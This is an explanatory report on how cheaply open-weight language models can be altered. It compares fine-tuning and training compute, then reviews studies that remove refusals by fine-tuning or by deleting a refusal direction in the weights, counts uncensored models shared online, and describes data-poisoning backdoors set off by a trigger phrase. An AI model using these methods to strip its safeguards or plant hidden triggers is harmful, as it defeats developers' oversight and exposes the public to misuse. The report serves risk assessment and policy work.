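# The small compute cost of changing a model's behaviour, and what it means for tampering and the release of weights

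## How the cost of changing a model compares with the cost of training it

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting the next token. A token is a word or a piece of a word, and developers count training text in tokens. The predictions depend on the model's weights, also called parameters, which are billions of numbers that the developer adjusts during training until the predictions are good. Training the weights from random starting values takes thousands of specialised processors weeks or months, but adjusting them slightly afterwards to change the model's behaviour can take one processor less than an hour.

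Changing a model takes much less compute than training it, which matters for safety because developers rely on training to make models refuse dangerous requests, and more training can undo the refusals. How much this matters depends on who can access the weights and which costs are counted.

### From raw text to a released model

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) divides the making of a model into two stages. In the first, pretraining, the model predicts the next token of ordinary text, and software compares the prediction with the real token and adjusts every weight slightly to make the real token more likely. After trillions of repetitions, the model has learned grammar and a great deal about the world, but it does not yet follow instructions or behave like an assistant.

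That comes from the second stage, which developers call post-training. Most of it is fine-tuning, which is further training on a much smaller dataset, such as sample questions with good answers. Safety training is the part of this stage that teaches the model to refuse harmful requests. It changes the same weights by much the same procedure as the earlier training, so anyone who has the weights can continue training the model with examples that teach it to comply.

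Whether outsiders hold the weights is the developer's decision. Under closed release the weights stay on the developer's servers, and users send text in and get text back. The developer can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw a bad version. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, give the example of OpenAI's GPT-4o: after an update in April 2025 made the model excessively flattering, OpenAI went back to an earlier version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model, meaning one whose weights anyone can download, run and alter. People were downloading it more than three million times a month, and no one can recall the copies. Users can also simply switch off any filter that comes with such a model. (The line between the two kinds of release is a little blurred, since some companies sell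 fine-tuning of closed models as a service.)

Casper and colleagues argue that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so a defence can at most make undoing them harder. If they are right, defences should be measured by how much fine-tuning and data it takes to undo them.

### Counting the arithmetic

The usual measure of training effort is the FLOP, a single arithmetic operation, and the usual estimate of how many a training run needs is

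C ≈ 6ND

where C is the compute in FLOP, N the number of parameters and D the number of tokens the model processes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, derived the 6 as follows. To make a prediction, each parameter takes part in about one multiplication and one addition per token, which gives 2N operations. Working out how each weight should change costs about twice as much again, another 4N. The estimate ignores the work of relating each token to the earlier ones in its text, which grows with the length of the text. For a model with 70 billion parameters and texts of 500 tokens, that omission comes to less than one percent.

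Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model, which has 405 billion parameters, on 15.6 trillion tokens. For that run, 6ND gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, which matches the figure the Llama Team published. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the same formula to a list of recent open-weight models. Mixture-of-experts models use only some of their parameters on any one token, so N counts only the parameters in use. Trinity Large, which has 400 billion parameters but uses only 13 billion per token, therefore took only about 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train.

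Pretraining a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12), or about 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Fine-tuning it three times over on a set of 1,000 examples, each 500 tokens long, means processing 1.5 million tokens, which takes about 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP by the same formula.

Changing the model here takes one ten-millionth of the compute used to pretrain it. For ordinary fine-tuning, this ratio does not depend on the model's size. Both compute estimates multiply the number of tokens by 6N, where N is the number of parameters, so the 6N cancels and leaves the number of fine-tuning tokens divided by the number of pretraining tokens.

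Converting FLOP into time requires a processor speed. When Meta ran 16,384 of Nvidia's H100 chips together, each performed about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second, 41 percent of its theoretical peak. At that speed, one chip would take 26 minutes to complete the fine-tuning run and 500 years, or 4.4 million hours, to complete pretraining.

Real training runs can use more GPU time than the formula predicts. NVIDIA's *Llama 3.1 70B* page reproduces Meta's figure of 7.0 million H100-hours for training a model almost identical to the example. That is 60 percent more than the formula gives. For the 405-billion-parameter model, the excess is about 17 percent. Errors of this size would matter to someone budgeting a training run, but they make little difference to a ratio of ten million.

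### Low-rank adapters, and what they save

The figure of half an hour on one processor applies only if the job fits in that processor's memory, and ordinary fine-tuning of a model this size does not fit. The software must hold the weights, a proposed change for every weight, and a running record of past changes. *Badllama 3* (Volkov, 2024) puts the requirement for a 65-billion-parameter model at more than 780 gigabytes, while an H100 processor has 80 gigabytes.

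The standard way round this is the low-rank adapter, or LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced. A model's weights sit in large tables of numbers called matrices. LoRA freezes each original matrix W and trains a small correction to it, so that the model computes with

W + BA

where B is tall and thin and A is short and wide. Multiplied together they make a matrix the same size as W, from far fewer numbers. Llama 3 70B works internally with vectors 8,192 numbers long, so a square matrix of that width holds about 67 million weights. With a "rank" of 8 (the width of B and the height of A), the correction takes 131,072 numbers, one for every 512 in the original. B starts out as all zeros, which means the adapted model begins exactly as the original and drifts away from it as training proceeds. At the end the user can add BA permanently into W or keep it as a separate small file.

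Hu and colleagues cut the number of trainable parameters in GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, about 10,000-fold. The saved file shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes. Training memory fell by much less, from 1.2 terabytes to 350 gigabytes, because the frozen model still has to be held in memory.

An adapter can cut the number of trained parameters by a factor of 10,000, but it cuts compute by slightly less than a third. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), an analysis by Thinking Machines, an AI company that sells fine-tuning tools, explains why. Ordinary training does three large multiplications with each matrix: one to make the prediction, one to pass the error back to earlier layers, and one to work out the change to the matrix itself. An adapter removes only the last of these, so the 26 minutes in the example become about 18.

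Compression finally brings the job down to one processor. In *QLoRA*, Dettmers (2023) fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48-gigabyte chip by storing the frozen weights at 4 bits each instead of the usual 16 and training an adapter on top. *FinLoRA* (2024) measured Llama 3 70B at about 43 gigabytes with this method, with 22 million of its 70.6 billion parameters trainable. Unpacking compressed weights takes some time at every step, so half an hour is somewhat optimistic for a run of this kind.

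Thinking Machines found that adapters learn as well as full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fall behind once the data exceed their capacity. Its rules of thumb are that a network can store about 2 bits per parameter and that memorising text takes about 1 bit per token. By these estimates, an adapter with 22 million parameters can store about 44 million bits, while the example's 500,000 distinct tokens need at most 500,000 bits. Such an adapter has ample capacity for a change in behaviour but far too little for a second pretraining.

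### Five units for one run

Studies of tampering (changing a model's weights, activations or training data so that it behaves in ways its developer did not intend) report the resources required as samples, tokens, FLOP, processor-hours or money. Here is the worked example in all five measures, at an illustrative price of $3 per processor-hour.

| Unit | Pretraining | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Samples | rarely counted | 1,000 |
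| Tokens processed | 15 trillion | 1.5 million |
| FLOP | 6.3 × 10^24 | 6.3 × 10^17 |
| Processor-hours at 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second | 4.4 million | 0.44 |
| Money | $13 million | $1.31 |

The columns stay in proportion only because the same speed and price apply to both, whereas published figures don't share a common speed and price. The number of samples is the least reliable measure of compute, because a thousand samples may be one sentence each or ten pages each, and the model may see them once or many times. In reinforcement learning, where the model writes its own answers and training rewards the good ones, one "sample" may involve many answers. One of the Thinking Machines experiments used about 10,000 mathematics problems, but the model wrote 32 answers to each, or about 320,000 in all. When someone slips a few hundred poisoned documents into a pretraining set, the number of documents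 doesn't indicate how much compute was used, because the developer unwittingly pays for the whole run.

The number of processor-hours needed to change a model depends on the processor. Volkov removed the refusals of the same small model in five minutes on one chip for under 50 cents, and in thirty minutes on an older chip that Google provides for free. Both figures are correct, but combining the hours from one run with the price of the other would make a comparison meaningless.

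Converting compute to money requires further assumptions. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, divides the FLOP by the processor's peak speed and by the share of that peak it achieves, then multiplies by an hourly price. For pretraining and ordinary fine-tuning, the group assumes a share of 15 to 35 percent, which would increase the example's 26 minutes to between 30 and 70. For reinforcement learning it assumes 5 to 20 percent, so the same FLOP can cost several times as much.

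### What the ratio leaves out

Labour is probably the largest cost this comparison leaves out. If a person writes the 1,000 examples at ten minutes each, the work takes 167 hours and costs about $5,000 at $30 an hour, nearly four thousand times the price of the compute. The ratio to the $13 million of pretraining compute is then about one to 2,600, rather than one to ten million. An attacker who finds a suitable dataset online, or has another model write one, avoids most of the labour cost.

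Failed runs add to the compute needed to change a model. Someone must choose the training settings, above all the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each step. Thinking Machines found that the best learning rate for an adapter is about ten times the best one for full fine-tuning, which a beginner may discover only by trial and error. If one run takes a ten-millionth of the compute used to train the model, ten attempts take a millionth. The ratio also leaves out the skill that reduces the number of attempts.

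Someone also has to check that the changed model works well. The usual measure for these attacks is the attack success rate, the share of test prompts on which the model behaves as the attacker wants. As Volkov points out, this rate counts attempts to answer, so a model that replies with gibberish can score well. Checking whether the answers are correct takes more work and, in a technical field, an expert.

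Running the altered model also takes enough memory for the full model, even if the only change is an adapter. At 16 bits per weight, Llama 3 70B fills about 152 gigabytes, which takes two H100s to hold, though compression reduces that to 38 gigabytes. Mixture-of-experts models need a lot of memory relative to their computation. Trinity Large does as little arithmetic per token as a 13-billion-parameter model, but it needs memory for all 400 billion of its parameters.

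The pretraining figure in the denominator is also incomplete, because it covers one successful run and leaves out the earlier experiments and later post-training. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Epoch AI studied developers including MiniMax and Z.ai and found that final runs took less than half of that spending. If that pattern is general, a developer's total R&D compute bill is more than twice the pretraining figure.

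### Why the ratio can fall while the danger stays put

The 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 model was trained on 1.8 trillion tokens, and the Llama 3 model of the same size on about 15 trillion. The example's fine-tuning run would use about one part in 1.2 million of the older model's training compute and one part in ten million of the newer model's, an eightfold fall. The run needs 6.3 × 10^17 FLOP and half an hour on either model, so the lower ratio does not mean that more people have the means to tamper with the newer one.

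The compute needed for fine-tuning can also rise while its ratio to training compute stays the same. A model ten times larger, trained on the same text, needs ten times the compute for both training and each fine-tuning run, and fine-tuning it takes far more memory.

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the training compute of leading language models is rising about fivefold a year. If a tampering method used a fixed number of FLOP, the ratio of its compute to training compute would shrink by the same factor every year, even if the method never improved. A falling ratio is therefore weak evidence that tampering is getting easier. The ratio does show how much of the developer's investment a tamperer gets for free. European guidance also uses it to determine who is responsible for a modified model, with a threshold of one third of the original compute.

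The absolute cost of changing a model is a better guide to risk than its ratio to the training cost, because it measures the money and time someone would have to spend. Reductions in that cost matter less once it is already low. A fall from $10,000 to $100 would let many more people change a model, while a fall from $1.31 to 13 cents would add almost nobody, since anyone who couldn't afford $1.31 of compute couldn't afford to run the model afterwards.

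## Removing refusals by fine-tuning or by editing weights

Anyone who holds a model's weights can stop it refusing by fine-tuning it on examples of compliance. They can also do this without training, by deleting the internal signal that leads the model to refuse, a method called refusal-direction removal or abliteration. Published versions of both methods have cost between nothing and about $200. It is harder to tell how much harmful help the altered model can then give, because most tests record whether a model answers, and few also assess the quality of the answer.

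### The first fine-tuning attacks

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, trained Meta's smallest Llama 2 chat model, which has 7 billion parameters, on ten harmful requests paired with compliant answers. The training took five weight updates, one for each pass through the set. The researchers tested the model before and after training on 330 other harmful requests, thirty from each of eleven prohibited categories, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5. The share of answers with the worst score rose from 0.3 to 50 percent. Training on fifty examples raised it to 80 percent, and using a hundred raised it no further. The researchers also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model, on ten examples through OpenAI's paid service. This cost less than 20 cents and raised the share from 1.8 to 88.8 percent.

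Training on harmless examples can also weaken refusals. Qi and colleagues wrote another ten examples that contained nothing objectionable and used them to train the Llama model to play an unconditionally obedient character. The share of worst-rated answers rose from zero to 72 percent. Ten harmless conversations can't have taught the model anything about fraud or malware, so its answers on those subjects must have come from its earlier training or been made up. Users can also do some of this damage by accident. One pass through a popular set of ordinary instructions raised the same model's share of worst-rated answers from 0.3 to 16 percent. Qi and colleagues suspected that safety training makes only surface-level changes to a model.

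Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, attacked the largest model in the family, which has 70 billion parameters, by training a low-rank adapter on a single processor. Renting the processor and generating a synthetic training set cost less than $200 in total. Of 783 harmful requests, the original model refused 744 (95 percent) and the altered one refused five (0.6 percent). A person read all the altered model's answers to check the count. For comparison, the researchers tried a simple prompting trick on the original Llama 2 models, which still refused between 35 and 55 percent of the requests in another set. They did not publish the altered weights or the training set.

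By July 2024 Volkov had removed the refusals of Llama 3 70B in 45 minutes on one processor, for less than $2.50, and a more efficient method cut the time to 30 minutes. The resulting adapter is a file of under 100 megabytes that anyone can download and add to their own copy of the model, so the training only has to happen once.

Volkov also describes a fall in the compute needed to remove refusals, from hundreds of processor-hours in 2022 to tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. The comparison is rough, because Volkov extrapolated the 2022 figure from a run that taught a much smaller model to follow instructions, which is a different task. The comparison also holds test scores constant and lets model size vary, so part of the fall comes from an 8-billion-parameter model matching the test scores of a 65-billion-parameter one.

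### Cost ratios for these attacks

The compute used in each attack can be compared with the compute used in pretraining, which Meta has published. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's paper on that model family, reports 184,320 processor-hours on Nvidia's A100 for the 7-billion-parameter model and 1,720,320 for the 70-billion-parameter model. For Llama 3, Meta reports 1.3 million processor-hours on the newer H100 for the 8-billion-parameter model and 6.4 million for the 70-billion-parameter model.

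| Attack | Spent on the change | Spent on pretraining | Cost ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues, Llama 2 7B | about 25,000 tokens (estimate) | 1.8 trillion tokens | 1 to 72 million |
| Lermen and colleagues, Llama 2 70B | at most 100 A100-hours (estimate) | 1.72 million A100-hours | at most 1 to 17,000 |
| Volkov, Llama 3 8B | 5 minutes on an A100 | 1.3 million H100-hours | 1 to 16 million, by hours |
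| Volkov, Llama 3 70B | 45 minutes on an A100 | 6.4 million H100-hours | 1 to 8.5 million, by hours |

Only Volkov published a running time. The figure for Qi and colleagues is the ratio of the tokens processed in five passes over their ten examples, assuming 500 tokens per example, to the 1.8 trillion tokens that *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives for Llama 2. At that ratio, the attack would take about nine seconds on one of the chips Meta used. Lermen and colleagues gave only a budget of $200. At $2 an hour, that would buy 100 hours of processor time, but some of the money paid for the training set, so the real ratio is smaller.

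The two Volkov rows compare A100 hours for the attack with H100 hours for training. An A100 does roughly a third as much arithmetic per hour as an H100, so the ratios in FLOP are closer to 1 to 50 million and 1 to 25 million. This makes no practical difference, because 45 minutes and 15 minutes are both negligible next to the 6.4 million hours that Meta used.

### Fewer examples and larger models

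Later work tried very small training sets on a wider range of models. *The Art of (Mis)alignment* (2026) compared sets of 13 to 390 examples. Training an adapter on just 13 examples, one from each of 13 categories, made every model except Google's Gemma 2 markedly less safe. *Fool's Gold* (2026), a paper on defending released models, describes an attack called GRP-Obliteration that needs only one prompt, with no sample answer, and leaves the model about as useful as before.

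The number of examples is a poor guide to compute in that last case. GRP-Obliteration uses reinforcement learning, so training on one prompt may take more computation than training on ten worked examples. A smaller training set certainly saves labour. At the rates assumed earlier, ten examples would cost about $50 to write.

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) studied how the problem changes with size by altering Llama 3 models from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. They fine-tuned the models on 51 harmful requests paired with good, compliant answers. The original Llama models typically complied with fewer than 5 percent of dangerous requests about biology, and the altered ones with as many as 95 percent. The exception was Llama 3.3 70B, which complied much more often than the others even before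 it was altered. Their software could not alter the 405-billion-parameter model on eight H100s, so they wrote a separate program to fine-tune a compressed version, and they could not try refusal-direction removal on that model.

Compliance alone says little about danger, because a small model may comply and know nothing. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore defined a model's effective dangerous capability as

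compliance rate × accuracy

where accuracy is the share of correct answers to multiple-choice questions on knowledge related to weapons of mass destruction. The safety gap is the difference between this product before and after someone removes the safeguards. Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55 percent for the smallest Llama to about 85 percent for the largest, and removing refusals barely changed it. If both models complied with 95 percent of requests, the product would be 0.52 for the small one and 0.81 for the large one. For nearly all the original models it was below 0.05. The gap therefore widens with size largely because bigger models know more.

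The product probably understates how much it widens, because each question has four options and a model that knows nothing would get a quarter of them right by guessing. After the usual correction for guessing, the small model knows about 40 percent of the answers and the large one about 80 percent. A more serious weakness, which Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge, is that the questions themselves are harmless. A model that can pick the right option may still be unable to write usable instructions, in which case the product would overstate the danger.

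### Deleting the refusal direction

Refusal-direction removal relies on how a model represents a request internally. As the model processes text, it keeps a list of numbers, called activations, for each token, and each layer of the network reads these numbers and adds to them. In Llama 3 70B the list has 8,192 entries, so it can be treated as a point in a space with 8,192 dimensions. Researchers have found that some properties of a text, such as its sentiment or language, correspond to directions in such a space.

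Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction in a model's activations that corresponds to refusing. They ran the model on a set of harmful requests and a set of harmless ones, averaged the activations for each set, and subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one. Because activations change from layer to layer, this gave many candidate directions. They kept the one that best controlled refusal, so that the model stopped refusing when they removed it, started refusing when they added it, and otherwise changed as little as possible.

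Deleting a direction is a projection. If r is the arrow, scaled to length one, and x is a list of activations, the new activations are

x′ = x − (r · x) r

The product r · x measures how far x points along r, and the formula subtracts that much from x in the direction of r. In two dimensions, with r pointing along the horizontal axis, the point (3, 4) becomes (0, 4). Doing this at every step while the model runs would be inconvenient, but the same subtraction can be applied to the weights. After it is applied to each matrix that adds to the activations, no layer can add anything along r, and the model behaves exactly as if the subtraction were done at every step.

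The method needs no training because the direction is already in the model. Finding it only requires running the model, which takes about a third as much arithmetic per token as training, and the edit itself is one calculation per matrix. The method also needs no examples of harmful answers, only requests. Arditi and colleagues put the cost for a 70-billion-parameter model at less than $5.

They found such a direction in all 13 chat models they tried, from 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters. When they added it to Google's Gemma 7B and asked for three benefits of yoga, the model declined on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous, which is evidence that the direction governs refusal.

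How well the edit worked depended on the model and on whether it received its default safety instructions. On a standard set of harmful requests, the edited Qwen 72B complied 78 percent of the time. The edited Llama 2 70B complied 63 percent of the time without its default safety instructions and 4 percent of the time with them. The 63 percent figure is the relevant one for released weights, since whoever runs the model can leave the instructions out.

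The paper's title slightly overstates the role of a single direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) computed separate directions for eleven kinds of refusal and found that they differ. Refusals on safety grounds resemble one another more than they resemble refusals made because the model lacks an ability or the request is unclear. Deleting a direction also left other components of refusal in place. Yet steering a model with any of these directions had much the same effect on how readily it refused, which may be why using a single direction works as well as it does.

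### Whether newer models are harder to edit

If developers have improved safety training since 2024, or spread refusal over more directions, the edit should work less well on recent models. The developer of one popular editing tool reports that it does. Young (2026), in *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, tested this claim on five pairs of older and newer models. The study used several direction-based methods and a more flexible one that adjusts whole matrices until harmful requests produce much the same internal outputs as harmless ones. An automatic judge counted refusals on 972 harmful requests.

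Whether the newer model kept more refusal than its predecessor depended on the pair of models and the method. After direction-based editing, the newer model kept anywhere from 1 point less refusal to 37 points more. After the flexible edit, the range was from 26 points less to 34 points more. One method left an older 32-billion-parameter OLMo model refusing 4 percent of requests and the newer one refusing 65 percent. The flexible edit got the newer model down to 11 percent, so the first result overstates the gain in robustness.

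An attacker can try every method and keep the best result, so the lowest refusal rate for each model is probably the most useful number. These are the lowest in Young's results:

| Older and newer model | Refusals before editing | Lowest refusals after editing |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 77%, 90% | 4%, 14% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88%, 89% | 27%, 1% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83%, 84% | 4%, 11% |
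| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 56%, 74% | 4%, 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72%, 89% | 5%, 18% |

Refusals were somewhat harder to remove from three of the newer models than from their predecessors, no harder to remove from Mistral's, and much easier to remove from Gemma's. No single row is strong evidence, because most of the entries come from one run each, and when Young repeated the runs on the smallest pair, the results varied with a standard deviation of about 9 points. Young also set a fixed search budget, which a determined attacker could exceed. Hobbyists had already published a version of Qwen3.8-27B that refused 1.4 percent of the same requests, compared with 14 percent for Young's best.

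### What the altered model loses

These attacks remove a model's refusals with small losses on standard tests. The table uses three of these tests: MMLU, multiple-choice exam questions in 57 subjects; GSM8K, school mathematics problems that take several steps; and TruthfulQA, questions that people often answer wrongly because of a popular misconception.

| Source | Method | Model | Test | Before | After |
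|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lermen and colleagues | fine-tuning | Llama 2 70B | MMLU | 62 | 63 |
| Volkov | fine-tuning | Llama 3 8B | GSM8K | 76.0 | 67.6 |
| Volkov | fine-tuning | Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 91.6 | 87.0 |
| Arditi and colleagues | direction removal | Llama 3 70B | MMLU | 79.9 | 79.8 |
| Arditi and colleagues | direction removal | Llama 3 70B | GSM8K | 91.2 | 90.8 |
| Arditi and colleagues | direction removal | Llama 3 70B | TruthfulQA | 61.8 | 59.5 |

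Fine-tuning seems to lower scores on mathematics more than on exam questions, but Volkov used abridged tests, so a difference of a few points may be noise. Arditi and colleagues found a small drop on TruthfulQA across the models they edited. They note that the test covers conspiracies and stereotypes, subjects on which an unedited model might refuse to answer.

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's writing. Dombrowski and colleagues had their altered models write answers to 100 harmless trivia questions and had another model grade them. Fine-tuned models typically scored 10 to 30 points below the originals, with smaller losses in larger models, even though their multiple-choice accuracy had hardly changed. Removing the refusal direction made no clear difference to the grades. Lermen and colleagues reported no loss from fine-tuning, but the two results need not conflict, because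 Lermen and colleagues used only multiple-choice tests. They also trained on about 5,000 examples, while Dombrowski and colleagues used 51, and a model trained repeatedly on so few examples may pick up their quirks.

Editing weights can also reduce a model's ability if taken too far. In one of Young's experiments, a refinement cut Gemma-4-31B's refusals by another 20 points and its average ability by 21 points. But four of the eight public versions that Young tested refused less than Young's own version, and their average ability was within a point of the original model's.

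### Willingness and competence

Refusal counts are also less reliable than they may appear. Many studies search the answers for stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which misses answers that avoid the question in other words. Young cites a comparison that measured agreement with human judgements on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Phrase-matching scored 0.37, and the automatic judge that Young used scored 0.61. Young also cites a practitioner's report that found 3 to 5 refusals per 100 requests by phrase-matching and more than 33 by an automatic judge.

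A model that no longer refuses may still lack the knowledge to answer correctly. In Volkov's results, fine-tuning raised Llama 3 70B's success rate from 7 to 96 percent on requests about chemical and biological weapons and drugs, where an attempt counts as a success, but left it at about a third on requests to reproduce copyrighted text, where only the correct text counts. The fine-tuned model was presumably as willing to answer these requests as any others, but it could not reproduce text it had not memorised.

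Studies that Young reviews support the same conclusion. In one, removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 10 to 47 percent but raised the score on a security task only from 0.46 to 0.50. In another, edited coding models agreed to plant vulnerabilities in software, but how often they succeeded depended on their size. A third avoided having to grade dangerous answers by training models to refuse harmless subjects and then attacking those refusals. Some of the attacks cut accuracy by as much as 92 percent, but they were jailbreaks, a term that usually means manipulating the prompt. Editing weights generally reduces accuracy far less.

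Removing refusals makes a model more willing to answer but slightly less capable than it was before. This is still a concern with large models, which have considerable ability to begin with. Direct evidence of how well they answer dangerous requests is missing. Dombrowski and colleagues knew of no benchmark that pairs realistic high-risk requests with experts' answers, and they note that publishing one could be dangerous.

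### Altered models in circulation

Most people who want an altered model don't have to make one. According to Volkov, a good version of Llama 3 70B without refusals was publicly available 20 days after Meta released the original. The International AI Safety Report (2025), a scientific review for policymakers, notes in its November update that people have fine-tuned many open-weight models to disable safeguards or perform harmful tasks.

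10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) gives the most detailed count. The company's researchers searched Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, and found 3,471 original "uncensored" models posted between January 2024 and March 2026, along with 8,164 compressed copies that run on ordinary computers. The originals came from at least 1,055 accounts, most of which posted only one. The researchers cite two earlier surveys, one of 8,608 models and one of about 11,000, but the methods differ too much for the three figures to show growth. All of 10a Labs' figures are approximate, because an AI model sorted the postings and nobody checked a sample by hand. The researchers also counted postings rather than distinct sets of weights, so some models may be counted more than once.

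Automation has clearly increased the supply. Uncensoring a model took some knowledge of its internals until November 2025, when a free tool made it possible with a single command. The number of new originals then rose from about 89 a month to about 338. Demand began growing before the tool existed. The researchers also found 1,643 programs on the code-sharing site GitHub that use or recommend uncensored models, and the number of these programs started to rise in mid-2025, as the models became easier to install. This suggests that the difficulty of removing refusals was no longer the main obstacle by then.

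They classified 411 of the programs, a quarter, as explicitly malicious, meaning that they were designed for purposes such as hacking, fraud or writing malware. The rest could serve legitimate or harmful ends. Few of the programs seem to have much of an audience. All 1,643 together had about 11,600 "stars", GitHub's equivalent of a bookmark, an average of seven each. Taking the models down would be difficult. Hugging Face no longer carries the account that posted 936 of the compressed copies, but other accounts still host many of the same models.

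Some uncensored models are offered commercially. Venice.ai, which sells access to 144 models, commissioned an uncensored version of Mistral Small 24B from a well-known producer and reports that the model refuses 2.2 percent of requests. 10a Labs found 73 repackaged copies of this version on Hugging Face. Venice.ai also sells access to a model altered with the single-command tool, and it charges 20 cents per million input tokens for one of its own uncensored models. Customers of such a service don't need a processor, the weights, or any knowledge of how the refusals were removed.

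## Poisoned training data and the number of samples it takes

Unlike fine-tuning or weight editing, data poisoning does not require access to the model's weights. The attacker places chosen examples where a developer will collect them, and the developer's own training run changes the model. The aim is often a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger, such as an odd phrase. Without the trigger the model behaves normally, so ordinary tests are unlikely to reveal the backdoor.

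The difficulty of the attack depends partly on how many poisoned examples it takes. Until 2025, researchers usually expressed this number as a share of the training data, which made large models look safer than they probably are.

### A fixed share of the data

In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) assumed that an attacker controls 0.1 percent of the pretraining data. They trained models with 604 million to 7 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens each, of which 100 million were poisoned. They considered this share realistic because earlier research had estimated that an attacker could alter 6.5 percent of Wikipedia. Wikipedia made up 4.3 percent of the dataset they drew on, so such an attacker could alter a little under 0.3 percent of the whole dataset.

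An attack that must poison a fixed share of the training data gets harder as models grow, because developers train larger models on more text. A common rule of thumb for using compute efficiently is 20 tokens per parameter. By that rule, a model with 600 million parameters needs 12 billion tokens, and an attacker who must poison 0.1 percent of them has to supply 12 million. For a model with 13 billion parameters, the attacker has to supply 260 million. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens, and 0.1 percent of that is 15 billion.

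The experiments could not show whether the share or the number of poisoned tokens mattered, because every model was trained on the same 100 billion tokens. Cutting the share tenfold therefore also cut the number tenfold.

### 250 documents

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, separated the effect of the number of poisoned documents from that of their share of the data by keeping the number fixed while the dataset grew. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch on 20 tokens per parameter, with 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents scattered at random through the data. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations three times, which produced 72 models.

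Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then the trigger, then random tokens, so that the model would learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test the attack, the researchers had the models continue 300 excerpts with and without the trigger and compared the perplexity of the outputs. Perplexity measures how improbable a text is. At a perplexity of 100, the average token has a probability of about 1 in 100. An increase of 50 already meant noticeably worse text.

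The attack failed at every model size with 100 poisoned documents but succeeded at every size with 250, where the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, published charts in which the two largest models start producing gibberish after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents. The attack may therefore have needed only slightly more than 100.

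The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. The largest model trained on 260 billion tokens, so these documents made up 0.00016 percent of its training data. The table compares the 250 documents with the number of documents of the same length needed to make up 0.1 percent.

| Training run | Tokens | 250 documents as a share | Documents in a 0.1% share |
|---|---|---|---|
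| 600 million parameters | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 7,100 |
| 2 billion parameters | 40 billion | 0.0011% | 24,000 |
| 7 billion parameters | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 83,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 155,000 |
| Llama 3 (not tested) | 15 trillion | 0.000003% | 8.9 million |

The last row is an extrapolation to a dataset 58 times larger than any in the experiment.

The older results fit the new ones quite well once converted from shares to token counts. Zhang and colleagues' gibberish attack worked clearly from 0.001 percent upwards, which was 1 million tokens, and the next smaller share they tried was 100,000 tokens. In the later experiments, the attack failed with 168,000 tokens and succeeded with 420,000.

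### Other behaviours, and fine-tuning

Gibberish is about the simplest behaviour an attacker could want, so Souly and colleagues also tested a backdoor that makes a model switch from English to German. To save compute, they resumed training Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, from a checkpoint saved halfway through. They varied the poisoned share of the training data from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model was trained on.

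The number was constant only for a given attack, so 250 is not a universal figure. In another test, the researchers resumed training at three different points and fed the model batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. At each point it took about four batches, or roughly 4,100 examples, to install the German backdoor. Part of the reason it took so many is that tightly packed examples are less effective, perhaps because the model gets fewer separate updates from them.

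The same pattern held in fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to refuse harmful requests unless the trigger was present. Increasing the harmless data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the attack success rate for a given number of poisoned examples. One model, trained on 100 poisoned examples out of 1,000, complied with 96 percent of harmful requests that contained the trigger and none that didn't.

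They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's paid service to switch to German. With 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples in total, success passed 80 percent at somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned ones. In the smallest set that is 5 to 9 percent of the data, and in the largest it is less than a tenth of 1 percent. The researchers fitted a formula to these results:

success rate = (2/n)^(0.9^β)

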